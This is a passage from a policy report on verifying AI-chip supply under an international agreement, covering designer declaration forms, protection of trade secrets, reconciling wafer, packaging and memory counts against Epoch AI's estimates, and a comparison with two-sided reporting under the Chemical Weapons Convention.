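Some chips would have two or more declarants, so the agreement would need a rule about who enters the quantities. For Trainium, Chan and colleagues' estimates for 2026 imply orders of about 62,000 CoWoS wafers by Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna, 26,000 by Alchip and probably 12,000 by Marvell. If Amazon declared all 100,000 and the other two declared their own orders, the total would be 138,000, with 38,000 wafers counted twice. To prevent this, only the customer of record for each order would enter its quantity in the lines that inspectors add up. Amazon would enter its own 62,000 there and list Alchip's and Marvell's orders separately, with their order numbers, so that inspectors could still check whether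 Amazon expected the same number as its suppliers had ordered.

If nobody declared a chip, every company that met the definition would be liable, as under the EPA's rule. This shared liability matters most when the companies are in different countries. The United States could penalise Amazon much more easily than Taiwan's Alchip, and if an intermediary were outside the agreement, the specification-setter might be the only company that any member government could penalise. The agreement could also forbid foundries to start producing a chip until the customer had obtained a declaration number for it. A company that failed to declare would then learn within days that production was blocked, long before a court could fine it.

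Intel would fall outside the definition when it both designs and makes a chip. It would report as a manufacturer, and a second form from the same company would be a poor check on the first.

### A model form

Each declarant would complete one form per chip per calendar quarter. The forms would follow calendar quarters because companies' financial quarters differ. Nvidia's second financial quarter ended on 26 July 2026, almost four weeks after the calendar quarter, and its fourth will last 14 weeks instead of 13.

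In the table, "promise" means a statement about the future and "fact" means something that has already happened. "Nobody, reliably" marks fields where inspectors would depend on the designer or intermediary because no factory has complete information.

| Field | What the declarant enters | Who else could supply it | Promise or fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and performance | Name, arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, and the number of logic dies and HBM stacks in each unit | Foundry for die size and transistor count; a laboratory for performance | Fact, once the chip exists |
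| Foundry and process | Foundry, factory and node | Foundry | Fact |
| Design or mask identifier | The foundry's number for the mask set, with any earlier version it replaces | Foundry | Fact |
| Wafers allocated | Wafers promised for each coming quarter | Foundry, for its own capacity | Promise |
| Wafers ordered | Purchase orders by quarter, with order numbers and any changes | Foundry, for its own orders | Promise |
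| Packaging slots | Units reserved and ordered at each supplier, by quarter | Foundry, if it does the packaging; otherwise the packaging house | Promise |
| HBM bought | Stacks ordered and received, by maker and type | Memory makers | Orders are promises; receipts are facts |
| Units received | Wafers, dies and finished units, including those sent directly to a contractor | Foundry or packaging house, for what it shipped | Fact |
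| Stocks by stage | Dies, HBM stacks, unfinished units and finished units, with their locations | Nobody, reliably; each factory knows only what it still holds | Fact |
| Losses | Dies and units scrapped, with the reason and place | Each factory, for its own losses | Fact |
| Deliveries | Finished units by recipient and date, with serial numbers where they exist | Nobody, reliably; a packaging house may know the first shipping address | Fact |
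| End customer | The company for which the chip is made, and any other declarants | Nobody, reliably; the foundry sometimes knows | Fact, if the declarant knows it |

The mask identifier would connect a designer's form with the foundry's. A product name would not work as well, because a company can sell the same die under several names, with some of its circuits switched off in the cheaper versions. A designer may also order new masks to fix a fault, so the form has to link each new identifier to the old one, or the corrected version could look like a new chip.

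The form also has to define a unit. Nvidia has sometimes counted each die as a graphics processor (GPU) and sometimes the whole two-die package. A company that switched from one to the other could halve or double its declared deliveries without any change in what it shipped. The safest approach is to count packages and give the number of dies in each.

The foundry could supply nearly everything in the first five rows, so the designer's answers there would mainly be a check on the foundry's. The designer would add the most information in the rows on stocks, deliveries and end customers.

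Inspectors should treat allocations and orders very differently from receipts and deliveries. A company that ordered 10,000 wafers and later cut the order to 7,000 has probably just sold fewer chips than it hoped, but one that received 10,000 and declared 7,000 has made a false declaration. Companies should therefore be able to revise allocations and orders without penalty if they date each change and keep the old figure. They could also correct mistakes in receipts and deliveries, but inspectors would expect an explanation and some evidence.

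Orders need a separate line from allocations because orders usually bind the customer more firmly. Nvidia (2026) said in its quarterly report for the period to 26 July that it can in some cases cancel, reschedule or adjust its supply agreements before it places firm orders. A single line would therefore mix firm orders with capacity that Nvidia could still give back.

### What Nvidia already discloses

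Nvidia publishes a schedule of its supply and capacity commitments, in billions of dollars. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia gave these figures:

| Financial year (ending in late January) | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | 92 |
| 2028 | 87 |
| 2029 | 88 |
| 2030 | 6 |
| 2031 | 5 |
| 2032 and later | 1 |
| Total | 279 |

Nvidia's commitments totaled $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a copy of the finance chief's commentary at Boardroom Alpha. By November 2026 they had grown nearly eightfold to $390 billion, which Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, identifies as supply commitments. Nvidia's inventory grew much more slowly, from $19.8 billion in October 2025 to $31.6 billion in July 2026. Commitments can grow very quickly because they require only a signature, whereas goods have to be made before they count as inventory.

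The schedule resembles the allocation lines of the model form but cannot replace them, because it combines memory with manufacturing facilities and current products with future ones. The $92 billion for the rest of the 2027 financial year is nearly twice Nvidia's cost of sales for two quarters at July's rate. Nvidia could be expecting rapid growth, building up stocks or helping to pay for factories, and the published total does not separate these.

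Even specialist reporters can struggle to break down the figures. Tom's Hardware reported $160 billion in memory commitments, but that is exactly how much Nvidia's whole supply category grew that quarter, so some of it may be for manufacturing facilities rather than memory.

Accounting values can also change when no chip has moved. In early 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations for the H20, an accelerator it had designed for China, after the United States began to require export licences for it (Game Industry Library 2025, summarising a later Nvidia filing). An H20 can still run AI models after its value is written down, so inspectors would need the number of chips in the warehouse, regardless of their accounting value.

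Nvidia sometimes publishes quantities and customers' names. On a call with investors in August, Nvidia (2026) said that AWS would deploy another two million GPUs between that quarter and mid-2028, the end of the second quarter of Nvidia's 2029 financial year. This is also a promise, and it gives no breakdown by product or quarter. Amazon would appear twice in a declaration system, as the designer of Trainium and as a recipient of Nvidia's chips.

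Another disclosure identifies a future site for Nvidia's hardware, a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion of an OpenAI affiliate's lease and power payments there. In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. By contrast, the October 2025 report that preceded the July 2026 one listed four direct customers that accounted for 22%, 17%, 14% and 12% of the money owed to Nvidia, but the summary does not name them.

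In November, Nvidia also announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which packaged chips sit, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the companies aim to reach the full additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. A rival could use these dates, but nobody can convert the increase into a number of chips without knowing the current capacity.

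Nvidia's accounts are unusually informative because AI hardware dominates its business. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Amazon's inventory, however, consists mostly of goods for shoppers, and Huawei, as a private company, publishes less than a listed one. Financial filings could help inspectors ask Nvidia better questions, but inspectors would learn very little from them about Amazon's Trainium chips or Huawei's Ascend chips.

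### Protecting trade secrets

Companies would have good reasons to object to the form. The allocations it lists for the coming quarters would show when a designer planned to launch a chip and how many it expected to sell. With this information, a rival could launch its own product earlier or bid for the same packaging capacity. If SK Hynix learned that a designer had reserved logic wafers for a million accelerators but memory for only 700,000, it could charge a lot for the missing memory.

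Records of what designers receive, order and deliver would contain trade secrets. Anyone who saw how many wafers a designer had received and how many working dies were on them could calculate TSMC's yield, which would be useful to its competitors Samsung and Intel. Delivery records would show which cloud companies were buying more and which were moving to their own chips. Amazon's form would list orders by both Alchip and Marvell, which compete for Amazon's work, so neither should be able to see the other's entries.

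Companies sometimes exaggerate this harm, since analysts already publish estimates of packaging capacity by customer and Nvidia announces some deals in detail. But such estimates can shift by a tenth within months, as Morgan Stanley's did for Nvidia, so an exact figure would be worth a lot to a competitor or investor who had only those.

One remedy is to have each company report only to its own government. Nvidia and Amazon would report to Washington, Alchip and MediaTek to Taipei, and Huawei to Beijing. Governments already handle confidential tax and export data, so most companies would probably object to this arrangement least. But it would do little to reassure the other side, because Beijing would have to trust Washington's summary of Nvidia's figures, and Washington Beijing's summary of Huawei's. Companies might also worry that a foreign government would pass their figures to its own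 chip industry. International inspectors would need at least some access to the original forms, perhaps on government premises where they could read but not copy them.

Aggregation means publishing or sharing only totals. It works well when many companies of similar size contribute, which is not the case for AI chips. In the May 2026 estimates, the American companies listed individually account for 1,384,000 CoWoS wafers. If the US government published that total, Broadcom could subtract its own 290,000 to find that Nvidia had at most 1,094,000. The estimate for Nvidia is 875,000, so Broadcom's upper limit would be only 25% too high, even before it allowed for AMD, Amazon and Marvell. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when one company dominates it, and by that standard the government could not publish this one. Aggregation also removes the order numbers and mask identifiers that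 inspectors need to match individual transactions, so it is suitable for public reports but not for the inspectors' own work.

Delayed release protects forecasts better than it protects deliveries. An allocation for the first quarter of 2027 is very sensitive in 2026 but much less so in 2028, when the designer has probably moved on to a newer chip. Inspectors, however, would need data on receipts and stocks within weeks if they hoped to catch a case like Sophgo's while the foundry was still making the dies. The public and other companies could wait years for that data or never see it.

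Sealed records would let a company commit to its answers now and reveal them only if a dispute arose. The company would fill in its form and compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. It would give inspectors the hash and keep the form. In a dispute, it would hand over the form, and inspectors would compute the hash again. A match would show that the company had not changed its answers.

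A wafer allocation is a fairly small number, so a rival with the hash could try every value from zero to a million until one matched. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the file before computing the hash. It can also hash each field separately, so a dispute over deliveries in March does not expose its orders for the following year.

A company could seal a false form as easily as an honest one. If forms could be opened only in a dispute, two companies that had agreed on the same false figures might never have theirs checked. Inspectors could make this riskier by opening a random sample each year. They would also need a rule for lost forms, since a company accused of cheating might lose its form on purpose. The company could deposit an encrypted copy with a neutral body, or the agreement could treat a missing form as a failure to declare.

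Sealing suits some fields much better than others. Future allocations are among the most valuable to competitors, but they are weak evidence of how many chips exist, so companies could keep them sealed until the quarter had passed. Inspectors need receipts, stocks and deliveries to find missing chips, so they would have to see those promptly and in full.

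## Matching designers' figures against factories' figures

Inspectors could compare a designer's receipts, stocks and deliveries with the factories' figures for the same chips. The arithmetic is easy, but yields vary and a chip takes months to pass through the supply chain, so two sets of honestly reported figures can differ by more chips than a violator would need.

### From wafers to packages

Inspectors would start by working out how many finished packages a batch of wafers should have produced:

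Expected packages = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

Suppose a foundry finishes 10,000 wafers for an accelerator with two logic dies. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 10,000 × 60 | 600,000 |
| Working dies | 75% of 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Packages started | 450,000 ÷ 2 | 225,000 |
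| Working packages | 95% of 225,000 | 213,750 |

If the designer reports that it received 200,000 packages, 13,750 are missing. That would be a serious loss, because a thousand H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in under two weeks.

But the 75% die yield was an assumption. At 70% the same wafers would give 199,500 packages, and at 80%, 228,000. The designer's figure fits a yield of about 70.2%, which is ordinary. Epoch AI puts die yields at the most advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with lower yields for large dies. Over that range, the 10,000 wafers could produce between 142,500 and 242,250 packages, so a gap of 13,750 proves nothing by itself.

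Inspectors can remove most of this uncertainty by asking how many dies passed the wafer test. If the test records show about 421,000 good dies, the yield was low and no packages are missing. If they show 450,000, only the packaging yield is still in doubt. Packaging yields between 93% and 97% would give 209,250 to 218,250 packages, so 200,000 would look too low. The designer could blame an unusually low packaging yield of 89%. That can happen with a new design, but the packaging house should then have records of 25,000 failed packages, instead of the 11,250 expected at a 95% yield, and perhaps the failed packages themselves.

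Memory shipments provide another test, which die yield does not affect because packaging houses attach memory only to dies that have already passed. If each package has eight HBM stacks, 225,000 packages need 1.8 million stacks. A designer that received 200,000 working packages at a 95% packaging yield should have used about 1,684,000. If the memory makers shipped 1.8 million stacks for this product, the designer would have to present the other 116,000 or explain where they went.

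### Balancing stocks and deliveries

The 200,000 would mean something different if it were the number of packages the designer had delivered to its customers. The rest might simply be in a warehouse. To check this, inspectors would use a second formula:

Unaccounted chips = opening stock + production − deliveries − scrap − closing stock

Suppose the designer began the quarter with 15,000 finished packages, received 213,750, delivered 200,000, scrapped 750 that were damaged in storage, and ended with 28,000. Every package is accounted for. If inspectors visited the warehouse and found only 20,000 packages, 8,000 would be missing.

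Both parties need to agree on what counts as production. Here it means packages that passed the final test, so the total already excludes the 11,250 that failed. If the designer also listed those as scrap, inspectors would subtract them twice and could overlook 11,250 missing chips.

Cambricon's annual report for 2025 is a rare public example of a designer giving both production and sales in units. According to Epoch AI, the company produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436, which would leave 10,237 for stock. The growth rates in the same report imply that it produced about 25,042 units in 2024 but sold 38,943, which would mean that about 13,900 came out of stock.

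Epoch AI reads the 2024 figures differently, treating the 25,042 as Siyuan 590 accelerators, Cambricon's main product, and the other 13,900 as small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres. Both readings could be right if Cambricon was selling off small chips it had made earlier. Separately reported sales of about 20,000 accelerators to ByteDance also fit, since they are roughly 80% of 25,042 and Cambricon's largest customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its revenue. But the published totals combine all products, so they cannot show whether the units that left stock were accelerators. A declaration that listed each chip's stock separately would show this.

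### Goods still in production

Timing can produce a larger false gap than yield. Suppose 77% of the chips a designer delivers in a quarter contain dies from wafers the foundry finished in the previous quarter, and the other 23% contain dies from wafers finished in the same quarter. The designer delivers 200,000 chips this quarter and 240,000 next quarter.

The wafers finished this quarter then have to supply 23% of this quarter's deliveries, or 46,000 chips, and 77% of the next quarter's, or 184,800. The total is 230,800 chips, about 15% more than the designer delivered this quarter. An inspector who compared the two totals would think 30,800 chips had disappeared, although everyone had reported honestly.

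Growth of 20% a quarter is not an extreme assumption. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful, but shipments of a single product can grow much faster. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. With the same 77% split, the wafers finished for TPUs in the second quarter would have exceeded that quarter's deliveries by 50%.

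The error does not shrink over a full year if growth continues at the same rate, because each quarter's wafers exceed its deliveries by the same 15%. When sales fall, the error reverses. A designer whose deliveries drop by 20% a quarter would seem to be delivering more chips than the foundry had made dies for, which could hide a real loss.

The solution is to count the unfinished goods. In the example, there should be enough dies in production for 154,000 chips at the start of the quarter and 184,800 at the end. The increase of 30,800 equals the number that seemed to be missing. Only the designer or design-service firm is likely to have the complete count.

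### Lot records and serial numbers

Inspectors could avoid much of this estimation by following particular wafers. Foundries process wafers in numbered lots, usually of 25. A test machine records which dies on each wafer passed, and a packaging house can record which dies it put into which package. Each chip gets a serial number after the final test.

At the example's yields, one lot would contain 1,500 dies, of which 1,125 would work. The working dies would make 562 packages, with one die left over, and about 534 packages would pass. Inspectors would not need to assume any of these numbers, because the records would give the actual ones for that lot. The quarter of delivery would not matter either, because if the lot was still in packaging in March, inspectors could look for its serial numbers in June.

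Inspectors could trace a random sample of lots rather than every lot. Ten thousand wafers make 400 lots, and about 26 of those lots would yield 13,750 packages. If someone had diverted 26 whole lots and inspectors traced 50 at random, they would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one diverted lot. If a thief instead took 34 packages from every lot, all 50 traced lots would be short. The thief could record the missing packages as failures, so inspectors should also ask to see some of the scrap.

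Matching by lot works only if the lot numbers stay with the dies from the factory through packaging. Packaging houses may combine dies from different lots in one package, for instance to match their speeds, so a record of which lots arrived on which day is not enough. Lot records greatly reduce honest errors of yield and timing, but the companies write the records themselves, so inspectors would still have to compare some of the numbers with real chips.

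### How close outsiders can get

Epoch AI has tried a similar reconciliation without any of these records. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold and how many wafers, packaging slots and memory stacks those chips must have used, then compares the result with the total supply.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue from AI computing products, which excludes most networking equipment. It divides this revenue among chip types, based largely on what Nvidia's managers told investors, and then divides each type's share by an estimated price. The main weakness of this method is the uncertainty in those prices. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000, and the same revenue implies 28% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

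Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave totals through October 2025, excluding sales to China. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% above |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% below |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% below |

The combined total is very close, partly because the two errors cancel. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or set the Blackwell price too high. Nvidia's numbers are also rounded, and the Blackwell total of 6 million on Huang's slide counts dies instead of packages.

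The comparison is also not fully independent. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, in January 2026 the group found a bug that had made its Nvidia model use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. That was a reasonable way to improve the estimate, but it means the Hopper model agrees with Nvidia's figure partly because Epoch AI fitted the model to it.

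### Amazon's missing million

The estimate for Amazon was much further off. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon does not sell these chips, so Epoch AI could not divide sales revenue by a price and worked mainly from Amazon's data centres. Satellite images and company statements suggested that about a million Trainium2 chips were running at two large sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips were at those sites.

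On 5 February, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". In March, Epoch AI adopted that figure in place of an estimate that was 1.1 million chips higher. Those extra chips, which never existed, would have had the computing power of about 730,000 H100s. Epoch AI's formal model of the data-centre evidence gave a central estimate of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure was just inside the range.

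A forecast based on factory capacity had come much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted from TSMC's packaging allocations that Amazon would get 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of almost 1.4 million. The forecast's accuracy was partly luck, since most of the chips had not yet been made, but it suggests that factory figures can be a better check on a designer than a partial view of its data centres.

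Even Amazon's figure is ambiguous. The company said on its investor call that it had "landed" "over" 1.4 million chips. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count seems to date from February, not the end of December. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities could change the count by perhaps 10%, or 140,000 chips. A declaration form that asked for units received by 31 December would remove most of the doubt.

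Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database shows how much the quality of an estimate depends on what the designer publishes. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which reports revenue in detail and has announced totals, and least confident about Amazon. For most of the database's 90% ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

Outside estimates for Huawei vary even more. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips, the research firm Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000. Inspectors who had only these estimates, which differ by as much as about 600,000 chips, could hardly tell an honest Chinese declaration from a false one.

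Misidentifying the model of chip can matter more than miscounting the chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which generations of TPU Google had bought and how quickly it had moved to newer ones. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only about 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%. Inspectors could match package counts exactly and still be badly mistaken about computing power if the designer had mislabelled the product.

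### Comparing chips with wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI estimates the components used by inverting the first formula. To find the number of wafers, it divides the number of chips by the number of good packages each wafer should yield. For memory, it multiplies the number of chips by the memory in each and adds an allowance for stacks lost in failed packages.

It also has to decide when the factories did the work. Its assumed lags are measured back from the sale of the finished chip:

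| Component | The event Epoch AI counts | Assumed lag | Range in its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | The foundry finishes the wafer | 10 weeks | 8 to 14 weeks |
| HBM | The memory enters packaging | 8 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging | The chip enters the packaging line | 8 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks |

A quarter has 13 weeks, so if sales are spread evenly over it, a lag of 10 weeks puts 10/13 of the wafers, or 77%, in the quarter before the sale. The timing example uses this figure. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI rounds the split to two thirds and one third.

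Small changes in the lag noticeably change the false surplus of wafers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a lag of 12 weeks for logic wafers instead of 10. With deliveries growing 20% a quarter, the false surplus would be 18% at 12 weeks, and from 12% to 22% over the full range of lags in the sources. An inspector with lot records would know the actual dates and not need an average.

Foundries' and designers' forms would also have to count a package at the same event. If one used the start of packaging and the other the end, they could report the same package in different quarters. Epoch AI counts a logic wafer when the foundry finishes it, because it estimates TSMC's output from revenue on shipped wafers. It counts packaging when a chip enters the line, because the public figures for CoWoS measure capacity.

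Epoch AI estimates the following shares of world supply for 2025. Amazon's packaging share is the four companies' total minus the shares of the other three.

| Designer | CoWoS packaging | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% |
| Not attributed | 13% | 10% |

The four designers used only about 10% of TSMC's most advanced logic wafers, and most of the rest go to phones and other processors. Total wafer output is therefore nearly useless for finding missing AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC made about 3.4 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres in 2025. A 1% error in that total would be 34,000 wafers, enough for over 700,000 of the two-die accelerators in the first example. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 3-nanometre wafers were between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Inspectors would instead need wafer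 counts for each AI chip's mask set.

Packaging and memory are more promising, since AI chips use most of both. Several outside estimates of packaging are close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI puts AMD's 2025 use at 55,000 CoWoS wafers, and JP Morgan puts it at 52,000. For Google, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and Global Semi Research 80,000. JP Morgan's figure for Broadcom is higher, at 96,000, and Epoch AI suggests that the extra wafers could include chips Broadcom made for customers other than Google, such as Meta. Inspectors could check this directly if Broadcom's declaration gave separate figures for each customer. The agreement on AMD and Google is encouraging, but analysts may rely on some of the same contacts at suppliers, so they could be making the same mistake.

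### What the leftover can reveal

The unattributed share in these public estimates corresponds to the unaccounted chips in the second formula. It covers designers that Epoch AI does not track, unused capacity, stocks held by partners, and mistakes in the estimates. In 2025, the unattributed 13% of packaging was about 84,000 wafers, enough for more than a million of Nvidia's B300 accelerators at 14 to a wafer. These estimates could not rule out a million secret chips, but they do not show that such chips exist.

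A large change in the leftover can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of new US export controls, Epoch AI could not attribute 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent Chinese companies about 7 million stacks in December, enough for about 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors, which use four stacks each.

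Epoch AI values Samsung's shipment at between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion, which would explain roughly half to two thirds of the gap. In the following quarter, with the controls in force, the unattributed share fell to 15%. Even a crude reconciliation had picked up a real movement of memory, which would have been worth investigating under an agreement. But Epoch AI could interpret the gap only because others had reported the stockpiling. The memory makers knew their buyers, so a declaration of HBM shipments by customer would have explained the gap without any modelling.

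Such signals are much weaker for a single quarter when the estimates are close to the limit. In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers' estimated use of CoWoS was 99% of supply, and in many of Epoch AI's simulations it exceeded 100%, which is impossible. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more because they depend less on how it assigns stocks to particular quarters, but they still contain the pipeline error when sales are growing steadily.

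### Why stock figures help with Nvidia

Sales figures leave out chips that factories have made but nobody has bought, and there can be a very large number of these. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, Nvidia had written off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimate of what an H20 cost to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. Either stock could have filled dozens of data centres.

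Epoch AI estimates the rest of Nvidia's stock from the balance sheet in a similar way. It starts with the $8.8 billion of finished goods from January 2026 and assumes that 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory relates to AI chips. It then subtracts about $2.45 billion for the 700,000 H200s and uses the estimated production cost of Blackwell chips to convert the remainder into a number of chips. It assigns the wafers and packaging in most of the unfinished goods to the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's accounts closed nearly four weeks after the end of the calendar year, so some of that work probably took place in January.

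The result is far better than nothing, but it relies on broad assumptions, whereas Nvidia has the exact number in its stock system. If the assumed share of AI chips in the $8.8 billion is off by ten percentage points, their value changes by $880 million. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so that error alone could change the count by nearly 140,000 chips.

AMD's accounts are harder to use because it also sells many ordinary processors. Epoch AI assumes that 15% to 70% of AMD's inventory relates to its Instinct accelerators. AMD held $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, so between $375 million and $1.75 billion of that would relate to accelerators. Epoch AI leaves out AMD's unfinished goods because many of those chips were sold in the next quarter, and it has already counted them there.

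The method does not work for Google and Amazon, because their partners hold many of the unfinished chips. To cover chips that were in production at the end of 2025, Epoch AI had to forecast the next quarter's deliveries. For Amazon, it extended the previous year's trend and estimated about 390,000 Trainium2 chips, give or take 30%. It says it probably understates both companies' use of components, particularly memory that a partner has bought but not yet packaged.

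Epoch AI based its forecast for Google on Broadcom's prediction of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for one quarter. It subtracted 40% for networking products, assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the rest, and arrived at about $5.5 billion and 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000 TPUs. Much of the uncertainty comes from the price. Epoch AI thinks Google pays about $12,000 for its seventh-generation TPU, but one research firm put the price at $8,000. A billion dollars would buy about 83,000 chips at $12,000 each, or 125,000 at $8,000.

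Broadcom's revenue is becoming a worse guide to Google's purchases as Broadcom gains customers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip as well as a new TPU. Epoch AI's forecast includes $6.4 billion of custom-chip revenue, and an error of ten percentage points in Google's share of it would change the estimate by more than 50,000 seventh-generation TPUs. Broadcom's records would show how many of each chip it had in production and in stock. These counts are where a designer declaration would improve most on public information, provided that the design-service firm had to file one too.

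Nvidia's revenue can also lag behind its production. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin accelerators by the autumn of 2026 but had recognised no Rubin sales in the quarter ending in July. TSMC had probably finished dies for many of them by then. An estimate of Rubin production based on that quarter's revenue would have been zero, whereas a declaration of stocks would have listed the dies and packages already made.

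### Following the chips to their owners

Deliveries are the last large item in the balance, and buyers' figures can be used to check them. Public evidence is thin here too. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, which Epoch AI interprets as a plan to buy about 340,000 Hopper chips during 2024. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000, which is 116,000 fewer than Epoch AI's figure. Meta has not confirmed whether it carried out its plan. Nvidia's delivery records and Meta's receipts would show how many chips Meta bought, if Nvidia's records also covered those that reached Meta through server makers.

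Epoch AI instead divides Nvidia's sales using what Nvidia tells investors. Nvidia has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, a group that sometimes includes Meta. Epoch AI combines these statements with analysts' estimates and the customers' spending, and assigns about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google.

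Counting chips in data centres would be a more direct check, but outsiders find only a small fraction of the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems identified from public sources and estimates that they account for only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A designer's delivery records would give inspectors a list of places to look.

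The ownership estimates do not explicitly include chips smuggled into mainland China. If Nvidia sells a server to a company in Singapore that secretly sends it to Shanghai, production still equals deliveries plus stocks, and the sales total is correct. Epoch AI estimates smuggling separately, relying mainly on criminal indictments and journalism. Better production figures would do little to improve that estimate, because the chips are diverted only after a real sale.

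### When the designer may be lying

Epoch AI's experience is good evidence that honest designers' figures can correct large errors. One sentence from Amazon led Epoch AI to remove more than a million chips from its estimate. The experience is much weaker evidence about dishonest designers, because Epoch AI had no confirmed count to test the companies' statements against. It estimated the number of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's revenue, then compared the result with Nvidia's own total. The rough agreement shows that Nvidia's figures are consistent with one another at plausible prices. If Nvidia had left the same chips out of both its revenue and its total, the agreement would have been just as good.

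Suppose that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips and announced 1.4 million to conceal the rest. Epoch AI would presumably have made the same correction in March 2026, making its estimate less accurate. Researchers reasonably trust a listed company's statement over their own guess from satellite images, because lying to investors is risky. Inspectors checking a rival country's companies could not assume that a company's statement was true. They would have to treat the 1.1 million-chip difference as unaccounted for until they had compared Amazon's figure with the number of Trainium2 packages that TSMC and the packaging houses had finished, under all three names on the orders.

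## How two-sided reporting has worked in other treaties

For decades, international organisations have compared two countries' reports of the same chemicals, nuclear material or weapons. The reports often disagree, and there is little public evidence that these disagreements have exposed cheating. But the share of reports that match ranges from about 30% to almost 100%, and much of this variation comes from how the reports are designed.

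### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. Schedule 1 consists of chemical weapons and their closest precursors, which have very few peaceful uses. Industry uses the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3, and trades more than half a million tonnes of those in Schedule 3 each year. Every member state must declare each year how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it traded with each other country, listing exports and imports separately. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, compares the exporter's figure with the importer's.

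According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), the OPCW records a mismatch only if the two countries' figures differ by more than a threshold, or if one country declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.

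The 2019 figures below come from the Stimson Center, and the later ones from annual reports by the OPCW (2024) and the OPCW (2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | Mismatched | Share mismatched | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The Stimson Center found that the rates before 2019 were similar. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the main causes but does not give the share of mismatches due to each. It calls drafting errors one of the most frequent. Some officials enter litres instead of kilograms, and "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Other causes include:

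- An official records the wrong chemical, which can create a mismatch for both the chemical on the form and the one that was really shipped.
- A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two countries declare it in different years and neither year matches.
- One country declares a mixture under a single product code, and the other declares its ingredients separately.
- The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through.
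- One of the countries does not file a declaration at all.

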